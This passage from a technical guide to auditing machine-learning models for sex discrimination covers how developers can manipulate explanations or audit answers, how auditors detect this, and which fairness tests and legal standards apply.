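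Goethals and colleagues point out that settings and random sampling leave room for choice even within one method, since a developer can rerun LIME until a convenient explanation appears. A developer can also choose among models. *X Hacking* (2024) describes a search through models, each built from defensible decisions about things like missing data, for one whose SHAP scores support the desired conclusion. If each defensible model independently has a 10% chance of ranking sex outside its top five features, a developer who trains 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.9²⁰). The auditor should therefore ask for a record of every model trained and every explanation run.

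Counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected applicant what changes would have led to approval, have the same weakness. Goethals and colleagues show eight of them for one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One changes only the applicant's other investments, and another changes only the bank account. Only one of the eight changes the applicant's sex, and it changes the other 13 entries too. A bank could therefore easily avoid mentioning sex, though the example is not evidence that sex mattered. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing, the use of explanations to make a model look fairer than it is.

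### Checking how a model treats the auditor's queries

LIME and SHAP send a model many artificial cases, and a dishonest model might answer these differently from ordinary applications. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a check for this:

1. Collect realistic cases and record the model's decision on each.
2. For any other case, find its 15 nearest neighbours among them.
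3. Score how well the model's decision on that case fits its decisions on the neighbours: s = d_other / (d_other + d_same).
4. Compare the scores of the artificial queries with those of ordinary cases held back for the purpose.

Here d_same is the distance to the farthest neighbour with the same decision as the case, and d_other is the distance to the farthest one with the opposite decision. The score s is 1 if all 15 neighbours received the same decision as the case and 0 if all received the opposite one. The final measure, Δ, is roughly the average score of the ordinary cases minus that of the queries, so a high Δ suggests that the model treats the queries differently.

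Carmichael and Scheirer tested honest and concealing models on three datasets. The concealed feature was gender in German Credit and race in the other two, one of which is used to predict violent crime rates in US communities.

| | Δ with LIME: honest | Concealing | Δ with SHAP: honest | Concealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
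| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

With SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 caught every concealing model without a false alarm. With LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. That range is too narrow to rely on, because Δ had a standard deviation of about 0.01 between repeated runs, and a real auditor must choose the threshold without knowing which models are honest. LIME is harder to protect because its artificial cases are less realistic, so even an honest model's outputs for them can look odd.

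The same scores can repair an explanation. The software discards suspicious queries, generates new ones and computes the explanation from those that pass. In most tests this made the hidden feature prominent again, but in one test with LIME on the crime data it only partly did so.

The models in these experiments were very simple. The discriminatory German Credit model rated every man a good customer and every woman a bad one, so the results may not carry over to a fine-tuned network with a subtler bias. Carmichael and Scheirer add that realistic cases can be expensive to collect, and that making many queries can be expensive or arouse the developer's suspicion. They did not test a model that conceals its behaviour only some of the time. The check tests for inconsistent treatment, so it would probably miss a model that treats all cases alike but was altered to produce harmless-looking scores.

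Another approach is to grade the explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated the LIME and SHAP experiment and found that the correct explanations always scored higher than the manipulated ones on a quality measure called AXE. In a real audit, though, the auditor isn't given the correct explanation for comparison.

### Hiding the audited cases

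Companies can also deceive auditors who collect decisions instead of explanations. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that change their answers to a regulator but not to other users. It shows that a regulator who judges the answers against a public dataset is easy to fool, because the company knows the dataset too. A regulator who has private knowledge of the true outcomes can prevent the deception under certain conditions.

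Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers a company needs to change. If the selection-rate gap is d, the largest gap the auditor allows is ε, and the smaller group in the sample has n_min people, the minimum is:

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up

With 200 men and 200 women and a gap one percentage point over the limit, two changed answers are enough. The auditor can try to catch this with cases whose real decisions are already known, for instance from the company's public service. If the company changes m of n answers and the auditor has k known cases, the chance of catching at least one change is:

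P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that the company doesn't recognise a known case as a trap. With q = 0.8 and 50 known cases, an auditor would detect the two changed answers only 18% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues therefore hide the auditor's sample from the company. The company first records its decisions on a large set of candidate cases. The auditor then retrieves some of those decisions using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which ones. The table shows the results for gender when the company wants to hide half of its gap and the auditor has 50 known cases.

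| | Gap | Answers changed: known sample | Hidden sample | Chance of detection: known sample | Hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.028 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS | 0.148 | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |

These figures come from formulas and depend on how cautious the company is. In both hidden-sample cases, the calculation assumes the company removes the entire gap to be safe whichever cases the auditor draws. A company willing to accept roughly even odds of failing could change only 75 of the 13,500 credit-card answers. That is about the same share as 38 of 6,750, so although the hidden sample makes passing uncertain, it doesn't by itself make changed answers easier to find.

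The method also works badly when one group is small. In a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, the chance of detection stayed below 3% even with 50 known cases. An auditor can avoid this by sampling equal numbers of men and women. The company still knows the candidate cases, and a good result on them may mean little if they don't represent its real customers.

### Proving which model the auditor tested

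Developers can also use cryptography to show that the deployed model is the one that was audited. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and it is infeasible to find other weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a particular output came from the committed model, without revealing the model.

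*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets a bank prove that each LIME explanation follows from the model and LIME settings it committed to, though the settings can instead be made public. The customer and the bank each contribute a random number to LIME's sampling, so the bank cannot rerun it until it gets an explanation it prefers. On census and credit data, proofs for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and rounding their weights for the proof reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

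Proofs of fairness measures can cover larger models. *FairZK* (2025) presents a system that generated a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The system proves bounds on unfairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a particular dataset.

A proof can be valid even when the explanation score it confirms is misleading. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a developer from training a model that discriminates but produces explanations that look innocent.

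Proofs based on test data have a similar weakness. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer who knows the audit data in advance can prepare a model that passes but behaves differently afterwards. One of their models could pass an audit that required 99% accuracy, yet was less than 30% accurate on new cases of the same kind. They demonstrated similar failures for fairness, and simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not expose the problem. Of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed, six were at least partly vulnerable, although some of the schemes' descriptions were too vague for a firm verdict.

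The proposed remedy requires the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test cases that are independent of the model and its training data. Public benchmarks don't meet this requirement. Neither does a test set from an earlier audit if the developer learned much of it during that audit, so an auditor checking a newly fine-tuned version needs new cases.

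## Tests to require besides attribution

A fairness assessment needs tests that directly measure decisions, errors and the use of information about sex. The table lists them in the order an auditor would run them. An auditor uses the first three to measure gaps between groups and the next three to look for the causes of those gaps.

| Test | Question it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | Do men and women get the favourable decision equally often? | Whether a difference is justified |
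| Error rates and calibration | Do the model's mistakes fall more on one sex? | Bias in the recorded outcomes |
| Subgroups | Does a group such as older women fare worse than women in general? | Groups too small to measure |
| Flip test | Does the decision change when sex changes? | Bias through anything the flip leaves alone |
| Leakage test | Does the model have information about sex? | Whether the model uses it |
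| Intervention on the representation | What happens to decisions without that information? | Information the intervention fails to remove |
| Monitoring | Do the earlier results still hold? | Changes too small or too recent to detect |

### Outcome gaps and their uncertainty

Suppose a hiring model shortlists 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 240 of 1,000 female applicants. The selection-rate gap is 6 points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.80. Both figures are estimates, because these 2,000 people are only a sample of those the model will judge. The standard error of the gap is:

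SE = √(0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76/1,000) ≈ 0.020

The 95% confidence interval for the gap is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 to 10 points. The interval for the ratio is about 0.69 to 0.93. With only 100 applicants of each sex and the same rates, the gap's interval runs from about −6 to 18 points, which is compatible with no gap or with one three times the measured size.

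A small sample therefore helps the company if the auditor treats "not significant" as a pass. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model as fair when the interval contains zero. Under that rule, the hiring model passes with 100 applicants of each sex and fails with 1,000. A safer rule is to set a tolerance in advance and pass the model only if the whole interval lies inside it. With a tolerance of 5 points, an interval of 2 to 10 points is inconclusive, and the auditor should report it that way. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) lists four possible responses to a measured gap: mitigate it, monitor it, collect more data or take no action.

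The auditor can calculate the necessary sample size beforehand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points at these rates, the auditor needs about 850 people of each sex.

### Error rates, calibration and biased labels

Measuring gaps in error rates requires larger samples, because a true positive rate is calculated only from people who have the outcome. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models to predict complications within 30 days of surgery at US veterans' hospitals. Their first test set contained about 34,000 operations, but only about 2,600 were on women, and probably fewer than 30 of those women died. The table shows the gap in the share of true cases each model identified.

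| Outcome | Women minus men (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 8.6 | −22.5 to 21.5 |
| Readmission | −13.8 | −22.2 to −7.3 |
| Pneumonia | −17.9 | −34.4 to −1.4 |

The models missed more of the women than of the men who were readmitted or had pneumonia, yet none of the three had a detectable sex gap in AUC. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, and two groups can have the same AUC while a shared threshold detects a smaller share of cases in one of them. The auditor should therefore measure errors for each sex at the threshold the organisation will use.

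Calibration is a separate check on the scores. A model is calibrated for both sexes if, among people with a score of 0.3, about 30% of the men and 30% of the women have the outcome. If the scores are too low for women, women will lose places even if the model ranks them well. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't have both calibrated scores and equal error rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, saw this conflict in models that decide whether a chest X-ray is free of disease. Models with smaller error-rate gaps between the sexes tended to have larger calibration gaps (correlation of −0.73).

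All of these figures depend on the recorded outcomes. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a disease, and doctors diagnosed all of the men but only 80 of the women. A model that reproduces the doctors' diagnoses exactly has a true positive rate of 100% for both sexes when measured against those diagnoses, although it misses 20 ill women. The auditor needs labels from a source that does not share the bias, such as a later test result or a second reading by people who don't know the patient's sex. Labels of any kind can be hard to get, and *P2NIA* (2025) calls access to true outcomes a strong assumption for an outside audit.

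A test set can also produce a gap between men and women because they differ in age or illness. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) adjusted for such differences between racial groups by resampling the test sets until the groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence. Before resampling, the model wrongly labelled 23% of ill Black patients in CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford, as having no finding. After resampling, it wrongly labelled 20%, the same as for White and Asian patients.

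The same resampling opened a gap between the sexes. The model had correctly recognised 79% of both the women and the men without a finding, but on the resampled set it recognised 78% of the women and 82% of the men. An auditor who wants to rule out differences in age or illness has to match men and women on these, and should also report the unadjusted gap. Resampling can't correct wrong diagnoses. Glocker and colleagues think that would require careful relabelling.

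### Subgroups such as older women

A model can perform well for women on average but badly for older women. Subgroups shrink quickly when the data is split by more than one attribute. In ChestX-ray14, the X-ray collection that Solomon and colleagues used, women aged 60 and over are the smallest of the four groups by sex and age, with roughly a tenth of the images. A test set of 11,000 images would include about 1,100 from this group. The rarest label, hernia, applies to 0.16% of all images, so at that rate the auditor would have about two hernia cases in the group to estimate an error rate from.

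*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting the size of each subgroup, its confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If the sample can't establish a gap, the subgroup counts as unresolved, not as fair. The auditor can then collect more data, pool similar groups or use other evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how the organisation applies its decisions. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) offers intervals designed for very small groups, where the usual formula is unreliable, though no formula can make up for having only two cases in a group.

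Checking many subgroups, however, can make a fair model fail by chance. With 20 independent checks at the 5% level, a fair model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The auditor should choose the subgroups in advance and adjust the significance level for the number of checks.

### Flip tests on tables

In a flip test on tabular data, the auditor should count the changed decisions separately for each direction, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average change in output. If switching applicants' recorded sex from female to male turns 30 rejections into offers and 30 offers into rejections, the average may be zero even though 60 decisions changed.

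Changing one column can create an unrealistic row. In *TabChange*, Dahal and Kacker (2026) first measure the mutual information between sex and the other columns, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the link is weak, they change only the sex entry. If it is strong, they train a network to encode the row without information about sex, then rebuild it for the other sex, so that related entries change as well. In 8 of 11 tests that changed a single attribute, their method produced more rows that were both realistic and close to the original than rival methods did.

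The plain and adjusted flips measure different effects. Suppose a woman works 30 hours a week. The plain flip turns her into a man who works 30 hours, so any change in the decision comes from direct use of sex. The adjusted flip might turn her into a man who works 38 hours. If only the man who works 38 hours gets the job, the model is responding to hours. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) describes a tension between changing sex with all else equal and also changing whatever goes with it. An auditor should report both results and list the columns that the adjusted flip altered.

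### Flip tests on pictures

The auditor has to edit or generate the second picture, because nobody can photograph the same person as the other sex, and then check the result. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used InstructPix2Pix, a program that edits pictures from written instructions, on 720 celebrity photographs from CelebA and 632 from LFW, another collection of faces. Five people then judged whether each edit had changed features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline correctly and left the rest of the face alone. Only 230 of the CelebA pairs and 144 of the LFW pairs passed.

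Even those pairs differ in more than sex. The program tended to remove make-up when it made a woman look like a man, and the researchers accepted such edits because rejecting them would have eliminated too many pictures. If a model changes its answer for one of these pairs, the cause could be the different jaw shape or the missing make-up.

Jung and colleagues then tested models that recognise blond hair. They trained one normally, a second to give the same output for both versions of a picture, and a third to match the normal model's average representation of the two versions. The error-rate disparity below is the largest difference between the sexes in how often the model gives a particular answer to people with the same true hair colour.

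| Training | Answers changed by the sex edit | Answers changed by a hair-length edit | Error-rate disparity (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.26% | 15.27% | 47.10 | 95.53% |
| Same output for both versions | 2.53% | 20.37% | 51.01 | 94.10% |
| Match the averaged representation | 4.44% | 10.85% | 13.23 | 93.08% |

The second model did best on the flip test but also had the largest disparity. With 230 pairs, the normal model's flip rate has an interval of about 6% to 14%, so the improvement to 2.53% is not chance. The researchers explain the mismatch by hair length, which correlates with sex in these photographs but is meant to stay unchanged in the sex edit. A model that learns to ignore beards and jawlines can rely more on long hair, and the hair-length edits suggest that this one did. A good flip-test result therefore applies only to the signs of sex that the edit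 changed.

An edit can also fail by leaving the apparent sex unchanged. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) reports an effectiveness of 77% for X-rays edited to show the other sex. If the remaining 23% still look like the original sex, a model that changes its answer for 10% of successful edits would appear to do so for only 7.7% of all edits. An edit aimed at something else can also change the apparent sex. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), a standard way of editing a disease into a chest X-ray also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex.

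The auditor can check for these faults before trusting the result:

- Run a separate sex classifier on the edited pictures to see how many edits worked.
- Measure where the pixels changed. For 480 pairs of edited faces, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) found an average difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it.
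- Pass each picture through the editor without changing its sex. If 3% of the answers change anyway, the editor's own traces explain that much of the flip rate.

Better generators should make these tests more practical for medicine. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used their edited X-rays to detect and reduce a shortcut in a disease classifier.

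### Leakage tests

A leakage test on the inputs tries to predict sex from the columns or pictures and needs no access to the model. To test the internal representation, the auditor freezes the network, replaces its last layer with a new one and trains only that layer to predict sex. People can't do this check by eye. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images, and the model's representation contained more information about the patients' demographics than the radiologists could see.

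Glocker and colleagues showed that a network can score high on this test without having learned to distinguish the sexes in its original training. They tested four networks: one trained to detect disease in all patients, one trained only on men, one trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and one with random weights. The first three predicted sex with an AUC above 0.90. The ImageNet network was trained without X-rays and the men-only network without X-rays of women, so in both cases only the new last layer could have learned to tell men's X-rays from women's. The auditor should always run the same test on an unrelated network, because only the difference between the two scores can be a result of the model's own training.

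A representation can also contain information about sex that the model doesn't use. Suppose it consists of two numbers, one that differs between men and women and one that rises with disease, and the last layer uses only the second. A leakage test would recover sex perfectly, but changing the first number would never change a diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. The main direction of variation in its representation separated men from women, while disease varied mostly along a perpendicular direction.

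Yang and colleagues found that leakage and unfairness were correlated in some comparisons. Among their models for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), those that encoded sex more strongly tended to have a larger sex gap in missed cases (a correlation of 0.59). This is consistent with the results of Gupta and colleagues, whose models all encoded sex about equally strongly. But a correlation across models doesn't show that a particular model uses the sex information it encodes.

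### Testing whether the model uses the information

To find out, the auditor has to change the information and watch the decisions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this by subtraction. With X as the representation and X̂(a) as the part of it that a linear regression predicts from attribute a, they computed:

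dependence = AUC(X) − AUC(X − X̂(a))

They trained a new disease classifier on each version of the representation, for ten findings and six frozen models, and averaged the results:

| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Loss of diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict and among the least useful for diagnosis, probably because it has little association with these ten findings, while heart failure often appears on an X-ray together with several of them.

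The subtraction removes only linear information. A small neural network could still predict sex from what was left, with an AUC of 0.97, so a more flexible classifier might use that remaining information. The study also found that removing race hardly changed the difference in AUC between racial groups (0.071 before and 0.070 after), but this result is likely with this method because subtracting a group's average shifts everyone in the group by the same amount. If the classifier weights stay the same, the ranking within the group, and hence its AUC, stays exactly the same too.

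For a hiring or lending decision, a more useful check is to keep the last layer fixed, subtract the average difference between men and women from its inputs, and count the decisions again. If the last layer is linear, this automatically closes the gap in average score, so a smaller gap in selection rates is expected. The change in accuracy is more informative. If accuracy falls, the removed component helped to predict the outcome. If accuracy stays the same and qualified women are selected more often, the model was using a shortcut.

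Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) intervene more thoroughly in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They give the network a second output that predicts the attribute, and multiply that output's training signal by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode the attribute more strongly, and a negative one makes it discard the information. They trained 125 models with 25 factors and checked whether unfairness rose as the models encoded the attribute more strongly.

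Brown and colleagues' main example was age and fluid around the lungs. In the original data, how strongly a model encoded age correlated only weakly with how unfair it was (0.22). The correlation rose to 0.67 when they selected the training data so that patients with fluid were 11 years older on average than those without, and it was not significant in balanced data. Models that encoded age equally well could still differ greatly in fairness, with performance varying by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after skewed training. A model for skin conditions encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no systematic effect on fairness, so that gap must have another cause. Brown and colleagues tested age and race, but an auditor can run the same test for sex.

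### What access each test needs

*Access Denied* (2025) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor send queries and see outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access lies between them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often have only black-box access. A company's own staff may have full access.

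| Test | Data | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | Real cases with recorded sex | Decisions |
| Error-rate gaps | The same, plus true outcomes | Decisions |
| Calibration | The same, plus true outcomes | Scores |
| Flip test | Rows, or pictures with checked edits | Freedom to send queries |
| Leakage test on inputs | Inputs and sex | None |
| Leakage test on the representation | Inputs and sex | Internal representation |
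| Removing the information | Inputs, sex and true outcomes | Representation and last layer |
| Retraining with more or less information | Training data | Full, with enough computing power |

The most basic tests depend more on data than on access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained networks to audit 1,650 small classifiers by estimating the gap in average output between two groups. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditing networks. Giving the auditing networks access to the classifiers' internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

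Access mattered more when the developer might be dishonest. In a second experiment, the auditing network had to tell whether the developer had reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different case. With only yes-or-no decisions, it did no better than guessing, however much data it had. It improved when it also had the model's scores and internal layers. The audited classifiers had just five inputs and were trained on artificial data, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real models. Still, a company that refuses access to internals has no good reason to refuse a large sample of decisions.

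### Monitoring after release and after fine-tuning

A gap measured before release can change when the model is used on new people. One of the models that Yang and colleagues trained on the Stanford X-rays had almost no sex gap in how often it classified ill patients as healthy (0.1 points, not significant). On X-rays from a Boston hospital, the gap was 3.2 points, because this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 points for men.

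They also compared ways of choosing a model for use elsewhere, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on the new data than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁹⁰, is impossible with only 42 cases and probably comes from comparing 1,000 resampled averages, so the advantage is less certain than it looks. Still, the result suggests that leakage tests can help developers choose a model when they can't test at the new site.

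Gaps also change over time. Davis and colleagues followed their surgery models for ten years after training, across 1.74 million operations. The software recalibrated a model whenever its overall calibration worsened, which happened six times for the readmission model. When fairness was drifting, these updates closed the gaps in some cases and widened them in others. The rule that triggered updates was based only on calibration across all patients, so it included no safeguard for women, who made up 9% of the later cases.

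An organisation should measure the gaps between the sexes at regular intervals and record which model version made each decision. Quarterly checks can produce false alarms. Over three years, a fair model has a 46% chance of failing at least one of 12 independent checks at the 5% level. Fixing a rule in advance, such as acting only when a gap exceeds the tolerance in two successive quarters, reduces false alarms. To measure error rates, an employer also has to assess a random sample of the applicants it rejects.

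Auditors should repeat the full set of tests, including those on the representation, after each round of fine-tuning. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an X-ray model in a single run by adding a small set of trainable weights, the effective number of dimensions in its representation fell by about 70%. Results from leakage tests run before such a change may no longer apply.

### A hiring model taken through all the tests

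The earlier hiring model shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women. The company fine-tuned it on managers' past ratings of applicants, and sex is one of its inputs. For the assessment, all 2,000 applicants also do a work-sample test, which examiners mark without knowing anyone's sex, and 400 men and 400 women pass.

| Test | Men | Women | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 30% | 24% | 6 (2 to 10) |
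| Shortlisted, among those managers rate suitable | 228 of 380 (60%) | 177 of 300 (59%) | 1 (−6 to 8) |
| Shortlisted, among those who pass the work sample | 240 of 400 (60%) | 192 of 400 (48%) | 12 (5 to 19) |
| Shortlisted, among those who fail it | 60 of 600 (10%) | 48 of 600 (8%) | 2 (−1 to 5) |
| Pass rate among applicants scored about 0.45 | 54 of 120 (45%) | 72 of 120 (60%) | −15 (−27 to −3) |
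| Shortlisted, aged 50 and over | 20 of 80 (25%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 10 (−3 to 23) |

The tests for a cause give these results:

- **Attribution:** the average SHAP score for sex is almost zero for both men and women.
- **Flip test on sex:** changing the sex column changes 6 of the 2,000 decisions, three in each direction.
- **Flip test on a proxy:** the largest part of the gap in SHAP scores comes from career breaks. When the auditor replaces every break with continuous work, the model shortlists 312 men and 285 women, and the gap falls to 2.7 points.
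- **Leakage test:** a classifier predicts sex from the representation with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 before fine-tuning.
- **Intervention:** without the sex-linked part of the representation, the model shortlists 295 men and 280 women. Of those who pass the work sample, it now finds 236 men and 226 women. Accuracy rises slightly, from 76.2% to 77.5%.

The model rejects 208 qualified women, compared with 160 qualified men. The company could still defend it with four of the other figures: the attribution score, the flip test on sex, the equal treatment of applicants whom managers rate suitable, and a leakage score that fine-tuning hardly changed. It could add that 80% of shortlisted applicants of each sex pass the work sample. All of this is true, but none of it accounts for the difference in rejections.

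The managers' ratings are the weakest part of the defence. Managers considered 80 fewer women than men suitable, although equal numbers passed a test marked without knowledge of sex, and the model learned from ratings of the same kind. The model's scores also underrate women, since women who score about 0.45 pass more often than men with the same score. Career breaks don't justify the gap either. Of the 280 applicants with a break, 41% pass the work sample, compared with 40% of the rest.

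The model disadvantages qualified women, mainly through career breaks and hardly at all through the sex column, and the company should not use it for shortlisting. The company should first remove career breaks from the inputs, replace the managers' ratings with work-sample results as training labels, and retrain the model. It must then repeat every test with applicants who were not in the training data, because the retrained model could rely on another proxy for sex. The result for women aged 50 and over is unresolved. At the rates in the table, the company would need about 250 older applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

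## What law and regulators ask for

Discrimination law in the EU and the US separates worse treatment because of sex from neutral rules that disadvantage one sex. These are called direct and indirect discrimination in the EU, and disparate treatment and disparate impact in the US. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) defines disparate treatment in lending as the intentional use of a prohibited classification such as sex, and disparate impact as unequal outcomes from policies that appear neutral. EU law does not require intent for either kind of discrimination.

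A neutral rule that disadvantages one sex can be lawful if the company can justify it. In the EU, the company has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. In US employment law, it has to show that the rule is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

| | Direct discrimination or disparate treatment | Indirect discrimination or disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
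| Example | A bank deducts points from women's scores | A bank rejects everyone with a career break |
| Most useful evidence | Flip tests, and records of why the developer chose each input | Selection rates, error rates, and whether the rule predicts the outcome |
| Non-zero attribution score for sex | Suggests that the model uses sex | Does not measure the disadvantage |
| Attribution score of zero for sex | Does not rule out a near-duplicate of sex | Does not rule out a gap |

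Near-duplicates of the sex column matter because a rule can directly discriminate by sex without mentioning it. The EU's Court of Justice treats refusing to hire someone because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination. A court might reason similarly about a model that favours the entry "husband", even if the sex column's interventional SHAP score is zero.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment in the US. A disparate-impact case under it has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

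1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The claimant shows that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Attribution can help with the first step by suggesting which input to investigate, such as career breaks in the hiring model, but the claimant still needs the selection rates. For the third step, the best evidence is a comparison of model versions. For example, the hiring model shortlisted more women and was slightly more accurate without the sex-linked part of its representation.

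### Whether explanations can meet the legal standard

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, argue that explanations computed after training cannot guarantee the insights that EU non-discrimination law needs. El-Sharif (2022) summarises the reasons. The explanations have familiar technical weaknesses, such as the randomness of LIME's sampling, and they do not make the comparison of outcomes between groups that the law requires. El-Sharif concludes that the explanations "cannot faithfully demonstrate the absence of discrimination".

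The technical objections depend on the method. For a small table, an auditor can compute SHAP values exactly, which removes sampling error. The objection about outcomes is harder to answer because it applies even to exact scores.

One reply is that courts do not require a guarantee. In EU sex discrimination cases, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove there was none. A non-zero score for sex, confirmed by a flip test, could help a claimant raise that presumption, but a company would find it much harder to rebut it with a score of zero. This is compatible with the conclusion of Vale and colleagues, who accept that explanations are often useful but object to relying on them alone.

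### Apple Card and Meta's job advertisements

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions. The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination.

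The bank also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department. The reasons included credit scores, income, debt and missed payments, all of which it could lawfully consider. Spouses who shared finances often had different credit histories, for instance if only one was named on the mortgage. The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The law required the bank to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit.

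Explanations of individual decisions could help show whether the bank had used sex, but the department needed the regression to look for a pattern across applicants. A regression that controls for credit history can find no difference between men and women even when men get higher credit limits on average. Suppose a bank gives a $10,000 limit to people with a long credit history and a $5,000 limit to everyone else. If 70% of men and 50% of women have a long history, the average limits are $8,500 for men and $7,500 for women. After controlling for credit history, the difference is zero. The regression doesn't settle whether the bank may rely on credit history. The department wrote that its findings did not prove access to credit was equal, and called for stronger rules on credit scoring.

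In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino cite the case, in which women "appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles", as an outcome that attribution methods struggle to explain. The department's analysis did not support that impression, so the case isn't evidence of a biased model.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reached the opposite result in February 2025, when it found that Meta had discriminated on the basis of sex in how Facebook showed job advertisements to Dutch users. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements without asking Facebook to favour either sex, then checked who saw them. Facebook showed advertisements for stereotypically female jobs mostly to women, and those for stereotypically male jobs mostly to men. The institute found that Meta had not rebutted the resulting presumption of discrimination.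 The institute's decisions are not legally binding.

Neither case depended on an attribution score. Global Witness used the statistics Facebook gives advertisers on who saw their advertisements, so it did not need access to Meta's model.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have long used a simple test for disparate impact in hiring. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact:

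Impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

The hiring model's ratio is exactly 0.80, so it just passes. With one fewer woman on the shortlist, it would fail. The ratio doesn't include qualifications, so it doesn't show that the model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small samples. Suppose a fair model shortlists 30% of each sex on average. By chance, the women's rate will be less than four-fifths of the men's in about 31% of samples with 20 people of each sex, 15% with 100 of each and under 0.1% with 1,000 of each. The opposite error is also common. A model that shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women on average would pass in 39% of samples with 20 of each.

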